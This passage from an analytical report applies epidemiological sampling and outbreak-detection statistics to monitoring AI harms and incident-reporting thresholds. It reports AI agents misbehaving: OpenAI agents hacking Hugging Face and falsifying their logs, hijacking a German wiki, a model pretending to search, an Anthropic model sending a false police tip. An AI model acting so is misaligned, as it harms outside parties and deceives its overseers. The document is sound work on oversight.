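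Detectors also miss events. If a detector misses half of them at random, a monitor needs 600 accounts instead of 300 in the Poisson case. At k = 0.001, the number rises only from 1,250 to 1,672 by Delgado's formula, because an affected account usually has several events the detector could catch.

### Many accounts, few records from each

A monitor with the budget to review 10,000 conversations can take one from each of 10,000 accounts or many from each of a few. Survey statisticians compare such plans using the design effect,

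design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of records from each account and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between records from the same account. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would be equally informative about the average. In one of Kaur's examples, m is 25 and ρ is 0.1, which leaves about 29% of the nominal sample. The table extends this to other ways of spending the same budget.

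| Accounts | Conversations from each | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 25 | 2,941 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 99 |

If the correlation ρ between conversations from the same account is 0.1, a monitor that reads only ten accounts can't get an effective sample size above 10/ρ, or 100, no matter how many conversations it reads. So it is usually better to read a few conversations from each of many accounts.

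Harm can also cluster by deployment and period. A sample of 10,000 accounts from one week and one model version provides little information about a flaw introduced by the next update. A monitor should spread the sample over versions, products and weeks, and report the effective sample size next to the number of records.

When a sample contains some failures, analysts can calculate clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests with groups of related questions. This method counts each group as one observation if the answers within it are perfectly correlated, and gives the usual standard error if they are uncorrelated. It may be unreliable for small samples. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

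A sample with no failures gives no estimate of ρ, so the cautious choice is to apply the rule of three to the number of accounts instead of the number of conversations. Using the effective sample size in the rule is only a rough correction, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. In the earlier example, clustering multiplied the variance by 11 but multiplied the number of accounts needed to see one event by only about four.

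### From one harmful event to its source

Once a monitor has found a harmful event, it can find more by tracing connections from that event faster than by sampling at random. Health workers who find an infected person usually trace forward, to people that person may have infected. They can also trace backward, to whoever infected that person, and then look for others infected by the same source.

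Backward tracing tends to lead to superspreaders. Someone who infected ten people is ten times as likely to be the source of a detected case as someone who infected one. If p(x) is the share of infected people who infect x others, the chance that the source of a detected case infected x people is x·p(x)/R. Endo, Leclerc and colleagues (2021), in *Implication of backward contact tracing in the presence of overdispersed transmission*, show that for a negative binomial distribution the source infected 1 + R(1 + 1/k) people on average. Leaving out the case already detected gives

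other cases from the same source = R(1 + 1/k)

With R = 1 and k = 0.1, tracing back from a detected case to its source would find 11 other cases on average. Tracing forward from the detected case would find one on average, whatever k is. *The role of directionality, heterogeneity and correlations in epidemic risk and spread* (2020) gives the backward-tracing average for any other distribution as the variance divided by the mean, plus the mean, minus 1.

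If R is 1.2 and k is 0.2, the source has a 62% chance of having infected at least five people, compared with about 8% for a randomly chosen case.

Researchers disagree about how many infections backward contact tracing prevents. Simulations by Kojaku and colleagues in *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (2020) suggested that each isolation prevented about 20 infections. *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing* (Juul and Strogatz, 2022) found only one or two per isolation. The earlier simulations had run each epidemic to its end and then deleted everyone downstream of an isolated person, even though those people might have caught the disease from someone else. In the corrected simulations, backward tracing did better than forward tracing when people were equally infectious throughout their illness, but worse when infectiousness peaked around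 the start of symptoms, as it does with COVID-19.

Two trials with real patients also had very different results. In *Empirical evidence on the efficiency of backward contact tracing in COVID-19*, Raymenants, Geenen and colleagues (2022) asked 659 infected students at a Belgian university about contacts from the seven days before their symptoms or test, instead of the usual two. This added 788 contacts, of whom 14.6% were infected, compared with 6.5% of students who came for a test because they had symptoms. Tracers found 42% more cases than they would have with two days. However, the extra cases were on average 1.8 days further into their infection, so there was less transmission left to prevent.

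In *The value of manual backward contact tracing to control COVID-19 in practice* (2023), Boelsums, van de Luitgaarden and colleagues started from 7,448 cases in Rotterdam and found no new ones. Tracing each case backward took about one extra working day. Fraser, Hughes and colleagues replied in *Added value of backward contact tracing for COVID-19* (2024) that the trial took place during a lockdown, when most infections happened in homes, schools and workplaces and the authorities already knew more than half of the sources. The tracers also didn't test possible sources without symptoms or investigate places. I find this explanation of the result convincing, but it also shows how easily the advantage in the formula can disappear.

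The formula suggests that an AI monitor should search the rest of an account's history after finding one harmful event. If accounts average 0.01 harmful events each and k is 0.001, the account behind a randomly detected event has about ten other harmful events on average. The monitor would have to search about 1,000 random accounts to find as many.

The source may also be the model or a tool rather than the account. If a shop's chatbot grants a wrong refund, the customer may have found a trick and used it repeatedly, which the account's history will show. But the latest version of the model may have misread the refund policy, and then other wrong refunds will be in the accounts of customers who used that version. Or the payment tool may have returned the wrong price, which would affect every chatbot connected to it, including those that run on other models. A monitor should therefore look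 for other cases from the same account, system version and tool. The last two correspond to the places that Fraser and colleagues wanted the Rotterdam tracers to investigate.

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, reading one agent's history would have shown only that agent's part. Looking for other agents that used the same message board would have led to about 1,200 of them.

### Sampling risky records more often

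Events found by tracing should not be used without adjustment to estimate the overall rate, because the monitor looked where events were most likely. Sampling that concentrates on risky records has the same problem, but weights can correct it.

In stratified sampling, the monitor divides the records into groups, called strata, and samples some more heavily than others. Suppose an automatic classifier flags 10,000 of a million conversations as risky. The monitor reviews 5,000 flagged conversations and finds 250 harmful ones (5%), then reviews 5,000 unflagged conversations and finds one (0.02%). The overall rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by each stratum's share of all conversations:

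0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.02% ≈ 0.07%

Without the weights, 251 harmful conversations out of 10,000 would suggest a rate of 2.5%, about 36 times too high.

The monitor should also review unflagged conversations, even though nearly all the harmful ones turned up among those flagged. The one harmful conversation found among the unflagged ones represents 198 conversations and contributes more than a quarter of the estimate. If the monitor had found none there, by the rule of three the rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.06%, which could more than double the total.

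The general rule is to weight each harmful event in the sample by one divided by its chance of selection, so an event with a 1 in 200 chance counts as 200 events. The estimated total is correct on average if every record has some chance of selection and the monitor knows that chance. Importance sampling of model outputs uses the same idea.

Adaptive cluster sampling adds tracing to a random sample of accounts. The monitor decides beforehand which accounts count as linked, such as those that use the same tool. When a sampled account has a harmful event, the monitor checks the accounts linked to it, then the accounts linked to any of those with harmful events, and so on until it finds no more. To estimate the rate of harmful events per account, the monitor replaces the count for each affected account in the original sample with the average count across its cluster of affected accounts, then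 averages over the original sample.

Suppose a product has 10,000 accounts, and 20 of them have 40 harmful events between them, all from one faulty tool. A random sample of 500 accounts happens to include one of the 20, and tracing finds the other 19. The cluster's average is 2 events per account, so the estimate is 2/500, or 0.004 events per account, which is exactly right. If the monitor had simply added the 19 traced accounts to the sample, the estimate would have been 40/519, about 19 times too high. (Linked accounts without harmful events count only if they were in the original sample.)

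This method makes better use of the first case but can't help find it. The random sample has a 36% chance of containing none of the 20 accounts, in which case the estimate is zero.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

The largest published test of random sampling for AI safety comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or giving unsafe answers about self-harm, and the rate of each kind serves as a forecast. After release, the researchers compare these forecasts with the rates in real use.

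OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dated August 2025 to March 2026. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between versions, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. A test set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI had used for launch decisions, predicted it correctly in 7 of 13.

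For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It had the smaller error for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Rates changed by at least half for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the simulation had the smaller error for 8 of those. Forecasts are most valuable when rates change, so the simulation is still useful, but 11 kinds is a small sample.

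The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

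Misbehaviour rates also changed from week to week within one version. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate changed more between weeks than between versions, although OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during that time. This supports sampling across many weeks to describe a whole deployment. For forecasts, Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations.

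The method measures rare failures poorly. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages, which fits its samples of about 200,000 conversations for each of the three earlier versions. A failure that rare has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in such a sample. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

New kinds of failure are harder to catch, because someone has to recognise them. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, the rule of three would put the rate of any unseen failure below 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues used a threshold about seven times as high, 0.00286%, because they assumed their automated audit would reliably detect a new kind of failure only if it appeared at least ten times. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead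 calculates a running upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure, and testing can stop once that limit is low enough.

Both calculations assume independent draws. Williams and colleagues sampled messages instead of accounts, so people who write more contribute more messages to the sample, and the error bars do not account for several messages coming from the same person. This may matter little for common misbehaviour, since the 700,000 conversations come from a very large number of users, but the true uncertainty could be much larger for a failure that a handful of users trigger repeatedly.

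### Sampling without access to private conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Estimates from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The WildChat estimates were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

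That is a surprisingly good result for conversations two to three years old, but it is much less reliable for AI agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had only one or two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

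### What privacy and cost rule out

Even OpenAI's own sample includes only users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. These conversations had no chance of being selected, so weighting the sample can't correct for their absence. If people who misuse ChatGPT tend to choose temporary chats, even a very large sample will underestimate misuse.

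OpenAI also removed the identifiers that link conversations to accounts. This protects users, but it prevents researchers from calculating k or the effective sample size afterwards. A company could avoid most of the problem by sampling at most one conversation from each account before it removes the identifiers, and weighting that conversation by the number the account had. It could instead replace each identifier with a random code that lasts only as long as the study. The code would also let the company find other harmful events from the same account, although linking more of a person's history makes them easier to recognise.

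The number of conversations needed for a random sample rises in inverse proportion to the rate of harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, a monitor needs to sample about 30 million, or 23 times as many as OpenAI analysed, and clustering would raise the number further. For each conversation, a model must write a new reply and another model must check it. Agents take more work to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses in a test with about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions.

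Stratified sampling could reduce these costs, and Williams and colleagues suggest it as a future improvement. Targeted tests can reduce them further if they separate safe models from unsafe ones well. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A monitor using ordinary prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 harmless answers to get as much evidence of safety as one failed attack provides. But an attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate. Even a good targeted test can't show how often ordinary users will encounter the failure, so a monitor still needs a random sample to estimate that rate.

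## When does a rise in incidents count as an outbreak?

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, according to Booth (2026). More harmful systems could explain the increase, but so could more users or more attention from journalists. Public health agencies have to consider similar explanations when cases of a disease increase, but they first check whether the latest count is higher than chance would explain.

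### An expected count and a limit

Health authorities in England and Wales have used the Farrington method since the early 1990s. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*. Each week, the method uses a disease's counts from around the same time of year in the previous five years to estimate how many cases to expect now. It gives less weight to unusually high counts, so that old outbreaks don't inflate the expected number. It also estimates φ, the ratio of the counts' variance to their mean, which is 1 for Poisson counts and larger for overdispersed counts.

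The computer then calculates a limit that the count should exceed by chance in only about 0.5% of weeks, and gives each disease a score:

exceedance score = (count − expected count) / (limit − expected count)

Diseases that score 1 or more go on a list for investigation, with the highest scores first. For example, if the expected count is 5 and the limit is 12, then 19 cases would score 2.

### How clustering causes false alarms

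Suppose a database normally receives reports of five incidents a month. If the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, 12 or more incidents would be reported by chance in about one month in 180. If they follow a negative binomial distribution with k = 1, the variance is 30 instead of 5 (so φ is 6), and 12 or more would be reported in about one month in nine. Here k describes how much the total varies from month to month, not how much sources differ.

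A monitor that ignores clustering would therefore raise a false alarm every nine months instead of the predicted one every 15 years. If it tracked 20 types of incident like this one, it would raise more than two false alarms a month.

Raising the limit solves that problem but makes real changes harder to detect. The table shows the limit that keeps false alarms to at most about one every 180 months, and the chance that any one month's count will exceed that limit after the mean doubles to ten.

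| Variation around a mean of 5 | 12 or more incidents occur | Limit needed | Monthly chance of an alarm after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Once in 183 months | 12 | 30% |
| k = 2 | Once in 13 months | 22 | 8% |
| k = 1 | Once in 9 months | 29 | 6% |

Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, found the same trade-off when they tested 21 methods on simulated disease counts. Two of the methods were regressions that differed only in whether they used a Poisson or a negative binomial distribution to set the limit. The Poisson version raised false alarms in 3.3% of weeks without an outbreak, compared with 0.7% for the negative binomial version, but it also detected more outbreaks (68% compared with 45%).

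The Farrington method allows for overdispersion but still raised too many false alarms. In *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012) blamed the method for using too few past weeks and discounting high past counts too heavily. Enki and colleagues tested a revised version on 959 series built from real disease records. The false alarm rate fell from 1.63% to 0.76%, or from about 16 to about seven false alarms a week across all the series, but the share of outbreaks detected also fell, from 57% to 51%. An AI incident monitor that had two years of data and discarded every spike as an outlier would have the same two flaws as the original method.

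Whether an alarm is false also depends on the purpose of the monitoring. Twelve incidents in a month may all come from one faulty product, which is worth finding even if clusters of that size appear every year. But a cluster of ordinary size is not evidence that AI systems in general have become more dangerous.

### Adding up small excesses

A limit on single counts can miss a modest rise that lasts for months. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the monthly excesses:

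S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − a)

Here x_t is the count in month t, and a is an allowance that lies between the normal mean μ₀ and the higher mean μ₁ that the monitor wants to detect. The sum stays near zero while counts are normal and climbs when they stay above a. For negative binomial counts, the allowance is

a = k ln[(k + μ₁)/(k + μ₀)] / ln[μ₁(k + μ₀)/(μ₀(k + μ₁))]

To detect a doubling from 5 to 10 with k = 1, a is about 7. Monthly counts of 8, 9, 10, 9 and 11 would not reach the Poisson limit of 12, but the running sum of their excess over 7 would go from 1 to 3, 6, 8 and 12. An alarm set at 10 would go off in the fifth month.

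Clustering makes false alarms more common with this method too. A single month with 17 or more incidents sets off the alarm, and such a month would occur about once in 50,000 months under a Poisson distribution but about once in 22 months with k = 1. Users therefore set the alarm level by deciding what average time between false alarms, called the average run length, they will accept. *Using statistical methods and genotyping to detect tuberculosis outbreaks* sets the level this way for monthly tuberculosis counts.

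*Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2008) tested a negative binomial CUSUM on nearly 14 years of daily case reports from Western Australia, in which two epidemiologists had identified 15 outbreaks. With about one false alarm per 200 outbreak-free days, the CUSUM detected 60% of the outbreaks within a week, compared with 40% for the best of three widely used alternatives. But the CUSUM used 28 days of past data, compared with seven for the alternatives. With seven days, it also detected only 40%, so the longer baseline probably explains much of its advantage.

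The settings can matter more than the choice of method. In Bédubourg and Le Strat's simulations, four CUSUM variants with default settings raised false alarms in 40% to 44% of outbreak-free weeks. Cautious settings can miss outbreaks. In a hospital study, *Lean back and wait for the alarm?*, a negative binomial CUSUM missed two of seven sporadic outbreaks that five other methods all found.

### Rises that come from the records

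The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. The totals in Atherton's 2025 roundup and the two roundups that followed were 101, 108 and 109. Under a Poisson distribution with the average of those three totals, a total of 148 or more would occur less than once in 10,000 quarters.

Any of the methods above would probably have raised an alarm. But Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that clusters in the new entries partly reflect what he chose to research. After reading about manipulated election videos in Kosovo, he worked backward through local news and added about 15 incidents from there. The new entries also include a backlog of older reports about self-driving cars and chatbots. Of the first 100 new entries, fewer than a third have incident dates in those three months.

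A monitor should therefore count incidents by the date they happened and correct the most recent months for reporting delay.

### Six phases of an AI harm

Abraham and colleagues combined such corrections with a scheme from public health. They place each type of incident in one of six phases, each with a different suggested response. For example, a regulator might only watch for new cases of a rare harm but immediately investigate an expanding one.

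| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, which may only mean that nobody has noticed any |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents increase faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate stays high |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Safeguards keep incidents infrequent and mild |

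A harm can also move back to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working.

The method first raises recent counts to correct for the delay before incidents reach the database. Since 2021, about 98% of deepfake incidents have reached it within four months, so only the last four months need adjusting. But the correction can multiply the latest month's count by up to five, so one extra report can add as many as five incidents to the estimate.

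The second correction is for exposure and the third is for media attention, measured by Google searches. For deepfakes, a rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.121). Serious incidents can also prompt searches, so this correction may remove part of a real increase in harm. The OECD uses a simpler comparison and finds that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though coverage of incidents seems to be growing.

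An algorithm then looks for change points, the dates when the average level of the corrected series shifts. It divides the series into segments, adding a division only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. Simple rules then assign a phase based on level and trend. Mengesha and colleagues instead estimate the trends in harm and exposure separately and combine them into one of four trajectories.

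### The deepfake case

Abraham and colleagues applied their method to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and found a lasting shift in March 2022. The database recorded 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month before the shift and 6.5 a month afterwards. For the remaining 43 months, the corrected signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its overall mean.

The increase in recorded incidents is obvious, but the correction for exposure is weak. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. The researchers combined the stars of eight tools for faking faces or voices into an index, halving each star's weight every 24 months. A star doesn't show that anyone used the tool, and the index leaves out commercial services. They also rescaled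 the index to run from 10 to 100, so measured exposure could grow at most tenfold, however much actual use grew.

The date of the shift is uncertain too. When the researchers tried different half-lives for the stars, the main break moved from March 2022 to February 2022 or September 2021. They link the March break to the release of face-swapping tools such as Roop, but their appendix dates Roop's surge in popularity to 2023.

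With a lower penalty, the algorithm found five segments instead of three. In this version, the signal rose in October 2021 and again in January 2023, and was almost back to its average from February 2025, even though incidents had reached a record 13.2 a month. Either the risk per use had fallen or stars had grown faster than use. The signal also measures incidents against a fitted curve that can rise over time, so the rate of harm can rise while the signal stays flat.

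The study's regression uses a negative binomial parameter of 1.5, defined so that the variance is the mean plus 1.5 times its square. In the usual notation, k is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The best-fitting parameter was 0.5 (k = 2), which makes the data about 200,000 times as likely, so 1.5 is a poor estimate of clustering. The researchers chose it because the better-fitting model left too little variation for the change-point algorithm. They report that the shift appeared with all four values they tried, so the choice matters more for setting alarms than for detecting the shift. With a mean of five incidents a month, a count of 12 or more would occur about once in eight months at k = 0.67 and once in 13 months at k = 2.

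### Why experts should declare the phase

Abraham and colleagues do not want an algorithm to declare phases by itself. For self-driving cars, phases calculated from news reports barely matched those calculated from California's official collision records. The results also depended on arbitrary cutoffs, and raising one slightly moved 26 of 128 months from "endemic, unmitigated" to "endemic, mitigated".

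The deepfake case needed a similar decision. Under the six-phase rules, the period after March 2022 counts as "endemic, mitigated". The researchers called it "unmitigated" because no outside measure had been shown to produce a lasting reduction in risk. This reason is sensible, but it comes from knowledge about deepfakes rather than from the incident counts.

Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts declare the phase after looking at the statistics, the incident reports and what they know about how people use the technology. They describe their framework as a way to structure expert judgment, not replace it. A formal process might also prevent casual remarks from being mistaken for findings. For example, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a newspaper headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

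As a test, the researchers read the reports on self-driving cars and identified when Waymo arrived in California, when Cruise expanded there and when Cruise stopped. These events matched some of the main shifts in the official records, so the reports contain useful information that monthly counts leave out. But the researchers did the reading themselves and also had the official records. A better test would give several independent panels only the news reports and check whether they agreed.

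### A separate alarm for severity

An alarm based on the number of incidents would probably miss a single large one. If a database normally receives five incidents a month and a sixth harms 10,000 people, the count is still unremarkable. Similarly, the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents but could appear as one entry.

The Farrington method for detecting disease outbreaks does not flag a disease with fewer than five cases in the past four weeks, but health authorities investigate every case of certain dangerous diseases. Those monitoring AI incidents could likewise investigate every incident above a chosen severity, whatever the monthly count.

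Weighting incidents by severity is a poor way to identify an outbreak. Abraham and colleagues tried it for self-driving cars and found a slight rise in the weighted total (p = 0.078) while the number of incidents stayed flat. But in a weighted total, ten negligible incidents count as much as one substantial one. If the monitor adds up actual losses instead and the tail index α is 2 or below, the sample variance doesn't converge, so past data can't provide a stable threshold for an outbreak.

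Counting only the incidents above a fixed severity, such as 100 people harmed, keeps a heavy tail from distorting the count, because an incident counts once whether it harms 101 people or a million. The monitor can apply the usual methods to this second series. Detecting a change in how far incidents exceed the threshold would require fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, and usually many more incidents.

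One severe incident is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that such incidents are becoming more common. If they happen once every two years on average, there is a 9% chance of two or more in a given year, even if the underlying rate stays the same. Chance can also produce an apparent quadrupling, from one severe incident in one five-year period to four in the next. With five incidents in total and a constant rate, at least four would fall in the second period 19% of the time.

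Suppose the true rate doubles to one a year. Even if we knew the old rate exactly and accepted a 4% risk of a false alarm, we would need about 18 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the change, and longer if incidents cluster.

Counting incidents above a lower severity level provides more data. If severities follow a power law with α = 1.5, incidents above a level ten times lower are about 32 times as common, and the monitor could detect a doubling in about seven months. This works only if moderate and extreme incidents increase together. If AI agents gained access to larger bank accounts, for instance, the largest losses could grow while the number of moderate ones stayed the same.

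## Where should thresholds for reporting and deployment be set?

A reporting threshold is the level of severity above which a company must report an incident. A high threshold leaves regulators with fewer reports to handle, but they may learn about a new kind of harm only after it has become severe. Deciding whether to deploy an AI system also requires a threshold, which is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity.

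### What companies must report

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists these as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The harm must have happened, so near misses don't count.

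Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires the provider to report as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and an incident. The most advanced general-purpose models fall under Article 55, which requires reports "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets more precise deadlines for these models.

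California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or injury, either because someone stole or tampered with a model's weights (its learned parameters) or because the developer lost control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. No one has to be harmed, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to elicit it.

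New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Its final version uses California's definition.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident or cybersecurity breach involving one of the most advanced general-purpose models | 15 days for most serious harm, 10 for a death, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure |
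| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, as in California | 72 hours |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Control incident or control near miss | Voluntary |

The federal process is much newer. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says it began in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but the form had failed to load. A White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for doing so. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during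 training and testing.

The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. These thresholds are far lower than California's, but the guidance is voluntary. SB 53 allows California to accept federal reporting standards in place of its own if they are at least as strict, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Voluntary guidance would probably not qualify.

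### Was the July 2026 attack reportable?

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was an early test of these rules. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

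The officials' reading is easy to follow for three of the four categories, since nobody died or was injured and the attack caused no catastrophe. Deception is less clear-cut, because the agents falsified parts of their own logs during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But a regulator would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, California's legislators had weakened a provision on hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred, while New York's bill at the time also covered potential harm.

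OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and that the duty to report serious incidents relates to market access. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers still disagree about whether the Act applies.

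Two other cases show the same uncertainty. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, mostly unnoticed. OpenAI later filed a report with the EU, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

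Deadlines also do little when the company doesn't notice the incident, because Article 73's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of it. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered the takeover of the wiki. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic didn't detect it until late September.

### What a high threshold leaves out

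Suppose the number of people harmed per incident follows a power law with α = 1.2 and a minimum of one person. If a law requires reports only for incidents that harm more than 1,000 people, companies will report about 1 in 4,000 incidents. By the top-share formula, these account for 25% of the harm.

The last column of the table gives the average number of people a new product harms in smaller incidents of this kind before it causes one large enough to report.

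| Report if more than | Incidents reported | Share of harm in them | People harmed before the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people harmed | 1 in 16 | 63% | 35 |
| 100 | 1 in 251 | 40% | 900 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,981 | 25% | 18,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 63,096 | 16% | 320,000 |

A regulator can estimate α even with a high threshold, because the part of a power law above any threshold is a power law with the same α. A higher threshold makes the estimate less precise. If there are 10,000 incidents a year, a threshold of 1,000 people produces about 13 reports in five years, and the standard error of α is about 0.33. A threshold of 100 people produces about 200 reports and a standard error below 0.1.

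The total number of incidents is much harder to estimate. Thirteen reports imply about 52,000 incidents if α is 1.2, but 13,000 if it is 1.0 and 206,000 if it is 1.4. All three values of α are consistent with the 13 reports. The calculation also assumes that the power law holds down to incidents with one victim, which the regulator cannot check without data on small incidents. So the regulator can't tell whether incidents are becoming more or less common per user, or whether a safety measure has reduced their number.

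Harm can also stay below the threshold because it is spread over many companies. Suppose a flaw in one model harms 50 people at each of 100 companies that use it. With a threshold of 100 people per company, no company has to report the harm, although the flaw has harmed 5,000 people. Sidhu and colleagues list counting such harm among the field's open problems. A threshold could apply to the total harm from one model over a period such as a month, but someone would then have to collect figures from the companies that use it. Matias and Zhang recommend reporting along the whole supply chain because developers of open-weight models often cannot see what happens to their models after release.

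### Do near misses predict disasters?

The dispute about near misses predates AI. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many safety managers concluded from this ratio, known as Heinrich's triangle, that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in proportion.

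Critics object that Heinrich's original data are unavailable, so nobody can check his ratios, and that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Their best-known example is the explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. BP had relied on low rates of personal injury as a sign of safety, but injuries from slips and falls are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Yorio and Moore (2018), however, found that among more than 25,000 American mining establishments, those with more nonfatal injuries were more likely to have a death later.

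Separating the triangle's shape from its cause resolves part of the disagreement. Any severity distribution in which large events are rarer than small ones produces a triangle. With α = 1.2, for every incident that harms more than 100 people, about 16 harm more than ten. But this ratio doesn't show that the same failures cause small and large incidents. If 990 of 1,000 incidents are wrong refunds and the other ten come from agents with access to a power grid, eliminating the wrong refunds would prevent 99% of incidents but barely reduce the risk of a disaster.

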